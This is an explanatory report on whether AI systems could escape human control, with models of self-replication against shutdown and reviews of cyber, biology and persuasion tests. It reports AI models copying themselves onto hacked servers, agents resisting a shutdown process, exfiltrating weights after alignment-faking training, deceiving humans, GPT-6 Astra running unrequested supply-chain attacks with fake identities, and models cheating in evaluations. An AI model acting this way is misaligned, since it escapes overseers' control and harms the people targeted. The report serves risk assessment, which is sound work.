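Karnofsky finds little reassurance in defenders having AI systems of their own, because those systems might share the attacker's goals. Suppose a hostile AI has a strength of 1 and the defenders have a strength of 10, all of it from AI. If 30% of the defenders' AI changes sides, the attacker's strength rises to 4 and the defenders' falls to 7. At 45% the two sides are equal. How well defensive AI protects people therefore depends on how reliable the systems are and whether they are likely to fail together. Defenders who all use the same model are more exposed to simultaneous failures than defenders who use several unrelated ones.

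*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* examines whether well-behaved defensive AI could stop an AI capable of takeover. It distinguishes a slow takeover, in which the hostile AI becomes part of many important systems before it strikes, from a sudden attack on existing weaknesses before its developer has released it. The proposed defences include better protection of computers, public health and infrastructure, checks on whether AI systems are trustworthy, and AI advice for human decision-makers. Checking AI systems before they get important jobs would help most against the slow takeover, while defenders facing a sudden attack could rely only on what they had already installed.

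The study also finds that defenders are at a disadvantage because they have to obey the law. For example, a defender may not be allowed to break into a stranger's infected computer to repair it, while an attacker can use that computer freely. Co-author Otto Barten writes that people disagree about whether attack or defence would win, and that planners should prepare for either outcome.

The balance between attack and defence probably differs between fields. Defenders can send a software fix to millions of computers within days, but making and distributing a vaccine takes months even if AI designs it in an hour. An attacker can choose the field where defence is slowest, so defences that are good on average may do little to reduce the worst case.

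## When an AI system could keep running despite attempts to stop it

Defenders who can't prevent an attack can still limit the damage by ending it quickly. If a system causes damage at a steady rate r, and people stop it after time T, the total damage is

D = r × T

Suppose an AI system runs online scams that cost victims $10 million a day. It does $30 million of damage if the police stop it after three days and $3.65 billion if it runs for a year. The damage is over 100 times greater in the second case, even though the system's capability is the same.

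Rare failures to stop a system can therefore account for much of the damage. If each such system has a 99% chance of running for three days and a 1% chance of running for a year, the average damage is about $66 million, and more than half of that comes from the year-long runs.

The ability to stop a system limits every harm that requires the system to keep running, including harms that nobody foresaw.

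Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stix and colleagues classify loss of control by severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard its consequences are to interrupt. Severe loss of control is "bounded" if its consequences are easy to interrupt and "strict" if they are hard to interrupt. Severity and persistence roughly correspond to r and T.

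### Growth against shutdown

An AI system self-replicates when it installs a working copy of itself on another computer without human help. This makes it harder to stop, because switching off one computer might remove only one copy among thousands. A system has self-sustaining autonomy if it can obtain its own computing power and keep running despite attempts to shut it down.

A simple model of this contest is

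dN/dt = (g − s)N

N is the starting number of copies, g is the rate at which copies gain new computing power and start further copies on it, and s is the rate at which people shut copies down. If both rates stay constant, N copies become N × e^((g − s)t) after time t. The table assumes 1,000 copies at the start and a shutdown rate of 12% a week.

| Growth rate per week | Copies after 104 weeks | Copies after 520 weeks |
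|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 125 | none |
| 12% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 14% | about 8,000 | about 33 million |

Each extra percentage point of growth makes the population after two years 2.8 times as large, which is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The total damage over all time, however, has a threshold where g equals s. If g is below s, the copies eventually die out after running for a combined N/(s − g) weeks, where N is the starting number. At 10% growth that is 50,000 weeks, so if each copy does $1,000 of damage a week, the total can never exceed $50 million. The limit rises to $100 million at 11% and $1 billion at 11.9%. At 12% and above there is no limit.

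Two systems on either side of this threshold could look almost identical in a test. At 14% growth, the copies do about $350 million of damage in the first two years, which is still comparable with the other cases, and $2.8 billion in the next two.

The ratio g/s is the average number of new copies each copy starts before someone shuts it down. Epidemiologists use a similar number for infections, and an outbreak can grow only if that number is above 1. Here the ratio is 0.83 at 10% growth and 1.17 at 14%.

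Chance can wipe out a small number of copies even when they multiply faster than they disappear. If copies independently multiply at 14% a week and disappear at 12% a week, the chance that they all die out is 86% starting from one copy, 21% from ten, and practically zero from 1,000. Finding an escaped system early therefore helps far more than one would expect from the growth rates alone. In practice, copies of one model are not independent because they share the same weaknesses, so a method that finds one may find them all.

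The supply of machines also limits growth. If only K machines can run the system and growth slows in proportion to the share already in use, the population levels off at K(1 − s/g). With 100,000 suitable machines and the same rates (g = 14%, s = 12%), it levels off at about 14,000. Raising the shutdown rate by two percentage points would eventually eliminate the population.

The least realistic assumption is that the rates stay constant. Defenders learn, and copies take over the easiest machines first, so the population tends to fall over time. Grey and Segerie describe an opposing effect, in which copies that are better at avoiding detection, earning money or resisting interference replace the rest. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 copies shrink by 2% a week and the other ten grow by 2% a week. The total falls to about 200 over the first 115 weeks and then starts to rise, so a shutdown campaign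 could look successful for two years and still fail. This requires copies to differ in ways they pass on. Exact copies of a fixed model would not evolve unless they altered their own instructions, software or training.

### What changes the two rates

A system can get computing power by renting it, by taking it over, or by persuading someone to provide it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives the rent for a chip that can run one of the smaller models tested as $1 to $2 an hour. A copy would have to earn $168 to $336 a week to stay online, and about twice that to support a second copy until that copy could earn its own rent. It would also need an account, and in 2025 tests models could not reliably pass cloud companies' identity checks. People can unintentionally help a system get past such obstacles. In 2023 tests that Grey and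 Segerie cite, AI systems claimed to have impaired vision to get humans to solve puzzles meant to keep out automated programs.

An AI system can use a hacked computer without paying rent, but the computer has to be powerful enough to run it. The largest model that Air and colleagues copied takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two high-end chips. Few servers on the public internet have that hardware. Two of the smaller models need only one chip and should fit on the best consumer graphics cards. As models become more efficient, more machines can run them, so g can rise even if nobody gets better at hacking.

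The shutdown rate depends heavily on who holds the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. For this reason, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested models whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can turn off every copy of such a model. If an agent relies on a model that runs only on OpenAI's servers, however, OpenAI can stop the agent and all of its copies by turning off the model. An agent can still copy its instructions and stored notes to other computers and call a commercial model from there. That takes much less skill than stealing the weights, but the company that runs the model can still turn it off.

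Detecting a copy may take longer than making one. In experiments by Air and colleagues, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. Copying leaves signs, such as large file transfers and heavy use of chips, but ordinary AI work produces much the same signs.

People could nearly always raise s further by switching off more computers, but this would harm everyone who relies on those computers. If removing the last few thousand copies meant closing every cloud data centre for a week, the closure would disrupt hospitals and banks, and governments might decide to tolerate a small population of copies instead. They could regret this if the population later grew.

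A human operator changes both rates. Criminals or a government could deliberately release a self-replicating agent, pay for its first computers, and replace copies as defenders remove them. Air and colleagues treat this as a separate threat from an agent that escapes on its own.

### The rogue-replication scenario

In 2024 METR published a threat model it called "rogue replication", about autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. For such a population to become a lasting problem, a system has to get through a series of steps:

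1. It gets its weights onto a computer that its developer doesn't control, or starts as a model that anyone can download.
2. It obtains further computing power.
3. It installs a working copy there, with the software that lets it act as an agent.
4. The copies survive attempts to find and remove them.
5. The copies repeat the process fast enough to outgrow the shutdowns.

The first step is a serious barrier for the most capable models. Developers guard the weights, and Air and colleagues note that the largest models may need specialised equipment that is hard to obtain. An escaped system might get around this by training a smaller model to imitate itself or by running a different model. These models would be less capable than the original, which might make them easier to catch.

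A large population also doesn't necessarily do much harm. Copies that spend nearly all their time earning rent have little time for anything else, so the need for a high g can lower the damage per copy. But if they earn the rent through fraud, the fraud that funds their growth is itself harmful.

### Tests of copying and of breaking in

Pan and colleagues tested the third step by connecting 32 language models to the same agent software and asking each system to make a separate, running copy of itself on a second machine it could access. They didn't tell the systems how to do it, and gave each one ten attempts in a sealed test environment. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once, including one with 14 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size), which is small enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% for models of that size to 70% for one with 123 billion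 parameters.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had previously reported that their models could do only a few of the important subtasks. Pan and colleagues got their result with models that ranked lower on public benchmarks, which suggests that much of the difference came from the agent software.

Self-replication appeared only in models that averaged above 39 on LiveBench, a general benchmark. Pan and colleagues describe this as a threshold of general capability, but ten attempts per model are too few to establish one. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all ten attempts 35% of the time, so a steep but smooth rise in the success rate could produce the same pattern.

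The study gave its systems access to the target machine, so it skipped the hardest part of spreading without permission, which is breaking in. Air and colleagues included that step by telling an agent to break into another server and install a full working copy of a model there. The server ran a deliberately weak web application, and the agent had to find the weakness on its own. The table shows how far some of the models got on the first target, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

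| Model | Took full control of the server | Got the model's files onto it | Installed a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |

OpenAI's models improved similarly, from no successes for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 to a 33% success rate for GPT-5.4. The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than copies of themselves, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. Only the Qwen models, whose weights are public, copied themselves.

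The Claude results are a real example of the jump in the chain model. In May 2025, Opus 4 broke in every time but finished only 6% of the time. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 was no better at breaking in, but it could do the later steps, and its overall success rate was 81%.

Leaving out refusals is reasonable when estimating the worst case, since anyone can retrain a public model to stop refusing. But refusals matter a lot in ordinary use. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time on the first target, so it produced a working copy in 7% of all its runs. GPT-5.4 refused 56% of the time and produced one in 15% of all its runs.

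The copies could also copy themselves. When the researchers started Qwen3.5-122B from a machine that an earlier run had taken over, it succeeded against the next server in 9% of runs and against the one after that in 6%. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to three more, in the United States, Finland and India, over 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction, and the researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

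At that speed, if every copy always found another target and never failed, one copy would become a thousand in about nine hours. The measured success rates would slow this growth, but a copy that succeeds in 6% of its attempts would still need only about 17 attempts on average to make another. At an hour each, those attempts would take less than a day, while companies typically take ten days to notice an intruder.

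The copy would still need 17 suitable targets, and Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main obstacle. Their agents did not have to search, because the researchers named the target and provided the right hardware. Each server also had one simple weakness, had no defences such as intrusion detection, and held login details in a place where real web applications rarely keep them. The results therefore show that the steps can work in sequence, but they do not provide an estimate of g on the internet.

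Tests of separate skills also show rapid progress. Air and colleagues report that scores on self-replication evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Such scores don't measure the chance that a model could escape. RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests, separately scores the skills of obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out, installing them elsewhere and persisting. In 15 of its 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a model with a 7% chance of success per attempt would reach that level.

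### Whether systems would do it unprompted

The agents in these experiments were following instructions. The likelihood of an uncontrolled population depends partly on whether systems would copy themselves without being instructed to.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when an automatic process keeps shutting them down. Each agent ran as a service on a group of connected computers, with orders to keep the service available, while the process repeatedly reduced the number of running copies. An agent could start more copies in the same managed group, where the process would remove them again, or set up a new group that the process didn't touch. Only the second response counted as success.

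Of the 21 model variants, 18 started extra copies in at least some runs, but 14 never set up a lasting new group. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its extended reasoning mode, set one up in 70% of runs. Some agents made wasteful numbers of copies and still failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, made more than three copies in 80% of runs but succeeded in only 20%. In terms of the growth model, these agents raised g without lowering s.

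An ordinary order to keep a service running was enough to make the agents work against a process that was shutting them down; they didn't need a wish to survive. The test is weaker evidence about whether agents could escape human control, because these agents had permission to create new services, and whoever managed the computers could have deleted all of them. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

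Liu and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment in which agents had to keep a service responsive as demand changed, with no instruction to replicate. Larger models in the same family were more prone to uncontrolled copying, but capability alone didn't determine how the agents behaved, since some highly capable models stayed within their limits.

Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), cited by Air and colleagues, trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied its weights out in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. Uuk and colleagues caution that such behaviour depends strongly on what the researchers tell the model and might reflect role-playing or following instructions. The UK AI Security Institute has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations.

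Air and colleagues expect the tendency to strengthen as developers train agents on longer tasks, since an agent can't finish a task if someone switches it off halfway. The argument is plausible for open-ended goals such as running a business, but weaker for tasks with a clear end. Developers can also reward agents for stopping when told to.

### How strong the evidence is

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. For each study, three of the reviewers independently judged whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold in the real world. Fixed rules then turned these judgements into a verdict on each property.

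They rated the evidence for loss of control overall as "weakly plausible" and the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative". These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, so "speculative" doesn't mean improbable. No study scored well on whether its results would carry over to real use.

The verdict on replication is based on only two studies. The review counted Pan and colleagues' experiment as weak evidence that models can replicate themselves, and RepliBench as weak evidence against it, because models fell short on some of the skills. Under the review's rules, the two cancel out. But the studies measured different things, so both results can be correct. A model may be able to install itself on a machine it can already use and still be unable to obtain machines or stay hidden. With more generous scoring, the verdict rises to "weakly plausible".

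The review, published in October 2026, only covered studies from before September 2025, so it left out the experiments that combined hacking with replication. Those experiments fill one gap the review identified by joining the steps into a complete process that ran without human help. They don't show whether a system could acquire resources and evade detection for long under realistic conditions.

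Several requirements for self-sustaining autonomy therefore remain undemonstrated outside laboratories:

- No AI system is known to have taken a leading model's weights from its developer and run them elsewhere. Claude Mythos Preview got out of a restricted test environment, and agents in an OpenAI test broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, but breaking out or breaking in is only part of the task.
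- No experiment has shown an agent finding enough suitable machines on the open internet, or earning enough to rent them and passing the identity checks.
- No population of copies has had to survive for weeks against defenders who were trying to remove it.
- Nobody has measured g and s under realistic conditions, so nobody knows how far current systems are from the threshold.

The lack of a demonstration is less reassuring than it would be for most technologies. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties. For example, releasing a self-replicating agent onto the internet to see whether people could stop it would create the danger being tested.

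Researchers could measure the shutdown rate, s, more safely by placing a harmless program that can't copy itself on computers whose owners had agreed to take part, then timing how long cloud companies and security teams took to find and remove it. If teams removed half the copies each week, s would be about 69% a week, and a real system would have to more than double its number of copies every week to outpace the removals. If they removed a tenth, growth of about 11% a week would be enough.

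## Controlled tests of cyber, biological and persuasive capability

In a controlled test, researchers give several AI models the same task, tools and opponents, so that differences in the results come mostly from the models. Such tests come closest to showing how the worst achievable harm changes with capability when access and defences stay fixed. Researchers can also use them to check a prediction of the chain model described earlier, that partial scores rise gradually while completed operations go from very rare to common.

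### The 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. The AI agent starts with access to the network, which nobody is defending.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* compares ten attempts by each of the leading models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never achieved a full takeover. Mythos Preview, announced in April, averaged 22 steps, 38% more, and achieved a full takeover in three of its ten attempts.

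These figures roughly fit the chain model. If every step were equally hard and an attempt ended at its first failure, averages of 16 and 22 steps would imply success rates of about 95% and 98% per step. Full takeovers should then happen in about 22% and 46% of attempts, but both AI models achieved fewer. Ten attempts are too few to rule out bad luck, but a likely reason is that some steps are much harder than others and stop many attempts. Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test provided no evidence of what it would have done to the equipment.

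AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are wide (7% to 65% for the earlier version and 26% to 88% for the newer one), so the apparent doubling may be partly chance. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before. This advance came from an update to an existing model.

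Scores on separate skills have also risen more steadily than the rate of completed attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, each of which tests a narrow skill, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 never completed the attack in The Last Ones, while GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

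The results also depend on how much computing the testers pay for. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes). Models were still getting further as they approached that limit, so an attacker with a larger budget could probably do better with the same model.

### Doubling times for cyber tasks

AISI measures progress with time horizons, as METR does, but uses cybersecurity tasks and a success rate of 80%. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024.

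Over a year, the horizon grows 2.8-fold with an eight-month doubling time and 5.9-fold with one of 4.7 months. The later estimate, 4.7 months, stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar pace from a separate study by the research firm Lyptus, which tested ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019, but 5.7 months since 2024.

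Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either AISI trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether these results mark a new, faster trend, and it can't find out with its tasks, because only six take experts eight hours or more and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so there are too few failures to estimate its limit.

AISI also capped each task at 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget for its simulated networks, so that it could compare old and new models. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Newer models gain more from large budgets, so a fixed cap may make progress look slower than it is.

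A shorter doubling time means capability is growing faster. Harm would grow faster too if each doubling of the horizon added as much to the worst case as the last, but the tests don't measure harm. A model that can do an eight-hour task instead of a four-hour one might be able to reach a hospital's backup system, or it might only be able to solve a longer puzzle.

### A hardened network

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models released that year had solved its next major test, Zero Energy. The test simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with much stronger security and no weakness planted for the attacker to find. AISI took five months to build it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's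 hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The table leaves out one GPT-6 Astra run that an unrelated technical fault cut short. The success rate rose from zero to 100% between Sol and its successor, the sharpest change in any of these tests. But a count of completed attacks doesn't show whether Sol came close to completing one.

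The security company Irregular compared the same two models on tasks of graded difficulty, using real, current software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra did substantially better than Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any in the top class, Elite.

Once a model succeeds every time, its success rate can't measure further progress. GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor both had perfect scores, but Astra's attacks were about 2.5 times cheaper and nearly three times faster.

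Several conditions made Zero Energy easier to attack than a well-defended company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that security software was running, but no people or AI systems responded to its warnings. One important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a set-up mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they still had no passwords. AISI plans to repeat the test with separate starting points inside and outside the network.

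AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the two models can do. The agents worked without human help, and a skilled person might have guided them past mistakes or given them better tools. Both models devised and tested new techniques when they met unfamiliar obstacles, a behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. This weakens the objection that models succeed only by repeating attacks they have read about.

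### Ability and propensity

A model's propensity is how likely it is to do something harmful without being asked. The network tests measure ability, because AISI told the agents to attack. In September 2026, AISI published a simulation that measured propensity by giving models a security exercise and recording whether they attacked targets outside it.

AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also created fake identities to deceive software developers. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only listed, local targets were allowed, Astra occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet.

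These percentages depend on both propensity and ability, since a model must attempt the attack and succeed. Suppose Sol tried in 25% of runs and succeeded in a quarter of those, while Astra tried in 36.5% and succeeded in 80% of those. These invented numbers would produce the same results, but Astra would be only about 1.5 times as likely to attempt an attack, rather than nearly five times. AISI found that Astra engaged in unrequested attack activity more often than the older models, so ability doesn't explain the whole difference.

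Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. A human supervisor could have refused, so some of these attacks might not happen in a workplace where someone reads the requests. The models may also have behaved differently because they detected that the environment was a simulation.

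OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI found Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive actions in realistic office and browsing tasks. OpenAI's results and the contrary ones can both be right, because the tasks and instructions differed. Propensity can fall in one setting and rise in another, so a single curve may not describe how it changes with capability.

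A model's propensity to cheat can also distort tests of its ability. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it tested sometimes cheated in its cyber evaluations by taking forbidden or out-of-scope actions to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol cheated in 12.6% of its attempts. A model that gets the answer through a forbidden shortcut may lack the skill the test was meant to measure, although finding the shortcut can also be a dangerous skill.

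A malicious user can also supply the harmful goal, so OpenAI plans separate safeguards against people who misuse Astra and against unauthorised actions by Astra itself.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, the most important tests involve people, because a language model can't handle cells or equipment without help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them access to either AI models and the internet or the internet alone.

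The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They tried five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type scientists use to carry genes into cells. The main outcome was success at three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, so they recruited too few people for the much lower actual rates. Given the internet group's results, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

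Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with an 86% probability that it helps at all. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

Partial progress favoured AI more clearly. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps recorded. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The chain model predicts this pattern before completed operations become common, but the trial can't confirm that completions would follow. The AI group did worse only at finishing the DNA assembly, for which the models often gave wrong sequences and materials. If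 better models kept making the same mistakes, progress at the other steps wouldn't help.

*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, makes the stronger claim that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach. Such a claim needs a comparison group. In the trial, five novices completed the core tasks using only the internet, so a novice's success with AI doesn't prove that AI made the difference.

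### What a trial from mid-2025 can't show

Most of the trial took place before GPT-5 came out. Participants could use GPT-5 from 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 from 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The results therefore provide almost no direct evidence about the models of late 2026. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that tools designed for biology already do. Someone could also connect a model to automated laboratory equipment, which would reduce the need for manual laboratory skill.

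Users may also get better at using AI. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, though a picture could help a model spot a problem that a novice can't describe. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show hand movements that are hard to put into words. But people who used AI more weren't more successful at growing cells, so extra use alone doesn't seem to be enough.

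The average result for novices is also weak evidence about the worst case. If one person in a thousand could use AI to complete a dangerous project, a group of 77 would have only a 7% chance of including at least one such person. Trained biologists might get more out of the same model than novices, because they can recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst-case risk from the most advanced models.

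Other parts of the trial made the work easier than a real attempt. The participants were given a laboratory and materials, which someone trying to make a dangerous virus would have to obtain without attracting attention. The tasks were also separate and partly simplified. The researchers also used models without the usual filters against dangerous biological questions, so a novice with an ordinary account might get less help if the filters worked.

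### Persuasion

An AI system that can persuade people can get them to act on its behalf. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and the University of Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Donations are better evidence of persuasion than changes of opinion, because donors give up money, while people can agree with someone in an experiment without giving up anything. But people often like giving to charity, and talking them into a crime or into ignoring a bank's fraud warning is much harder. People in experiments have also agreed to listen, while a scammer or a political campaign has to get people's attention first.

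A comparison between AI and human experts can show that AI is ahead, but not whether it got there gradually. Even if persuasiveness and fraud losses rise gradually together, the effect on an election can be sudden, because only one candidate wins. If 10 million people vote and the leading candidate is ahead by 100,000, slightly more than 50,000 of the leader's voters switching sides would change the result.

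If a canvasser changes one vote in every 200 conversations, changing 50,000 votes would take about 10 million conversations, or one with every voter in an electorate of 10 million. A persuader three times as effective would need about 3.3 million, which would still take human canvassers more than 80,000 working days in total at 40 conversations a day each. AI's main advantage may be that it can hold those conversations at the same time. The other candidate could use AI too, and voters who receive thousands of messages may stop reading them.

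An AI system may need to persuade only one employee to gain access to a guarded building or bank account. The harm then depends on the most easily persuaded person with the necessary authority, and average test results reveal little about that person. Requiring two people to approve each large payment would help, unless the same message fools both.

### From a successful test to real damage

The difference between a test result and real damage is easiest to see in cybersecurity, where the tests come closest to complete operations. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity authority, said that the Zero Energy result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The result also isn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive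 Capabilities*.

A security team's chance of stopping an attack depends partly on how long the attack lasts. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder each hour, an attack lasting 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra, would go unnoticed 11% of the time. An attack lasting 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, would go unnoticed 45% of the time. Both models always succeed in the test, but the faster one would be far more dangerous against these defenders. Many organisations are much slower to respond. Air and colleagues report a median of ten days to detect an intruder, which would give either model ample time to finish.

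An attacker also needs a way in, which most of these tests supplied. The NCSC still thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own, because many of them have weaker security than Zero Energy. AISI also tested a real system, using several models to search its own research platform for weaknesses. One model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data by combining five steps. AISI estimated that finding it cost less than £150. The search was authorised and no human defenders were trying to stop it, but nobody had planted the weakness.

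Safeguards add another obstacle for people who use commercial models. AISI switched them off for Zero Energy, while the public version of Astra should refuse such work. According to the UK government's December 2025 press release, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but they could still bypass every system in some way.

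For cyberattacks, this protection may also be temporary. AISI found that the best models with downloadable weights matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The NCSC therefore expects downloadable models, whose safeguards users can try to remove, to reach Astra's level during 2027. In biology, removing the relevant documents from a model's training data can help, but AISI found that later training may undo the effect.

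Running many attacks would also be cheap. $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's, at $168 each. Real networks differ from those used in tests, and an attacker who breaks into a real network still has to steal something valuable or disable something important to cause damage. A single supply-chain attack could affect thousands of organisations, and the damage would depend on how many installed the altered software before someone noticed.

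## How the worst harm grew with earlier technologies

Older technologies have a long record of how much damage they did as they improved, but AI doesn't have one yet. Explosives are the easiest to follow, because their strength can be measured in tons of TNT and people have been trying to increase it for about a thousand years.

### Explosives

Explosives improved slowly before nuclear weapons. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) rates each explosive by how many kilograms of TNT one kilogram of it can replace. The best rating rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, then reached about 4,500 with the Nagasaki bomb in 1945. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 500 years, the increase from 2 to 4,500 would have taken more than 5,000 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts it at about 7,000.

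Single bombs had been growing faster. Weapons and Warfare's *Introduction to Aircraft Ordnance* dates the British air force's first 8,000-pound bomb to 1942, its first 12,000-pound bomb to 1943, and the 22,000-pound Grand Slam to March 1945. Grand Slam had the force of 6.6 tons of TNT, according to The National Interest's *Grand Slam Was Biggest Bomb Ever Used in Combat*. The later yields in the table come from Wellerstein's *An unearthly spectacle* (2021).

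| Date | Bomb or test | Yield in tons of TNT | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1945 | Grand Slam | 6.6 | – |
| August 1945 | Hiroshima | 15,000 | 2,300 |
| November 1952 | First test of a US hydrogen bomb design | 10 million | 670 |
| March 1954 | Castle Bravo | 15 million | 1.5 |
| October 1961 | Tsar Bomba | 50 million | 3.3 |

The yields of early bombs are still uncertain. The established figure for Trinity, the first nuclear test, is 21,000 tons. *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021) raised it to 24,800 tons. Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026) estimated only 9,100 tons in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, which they think reflects the plutonium core alone. Even 9,100 tons would be about 1,400 times the yield of Grand Slam, so the jump is large whichever estimate is right.

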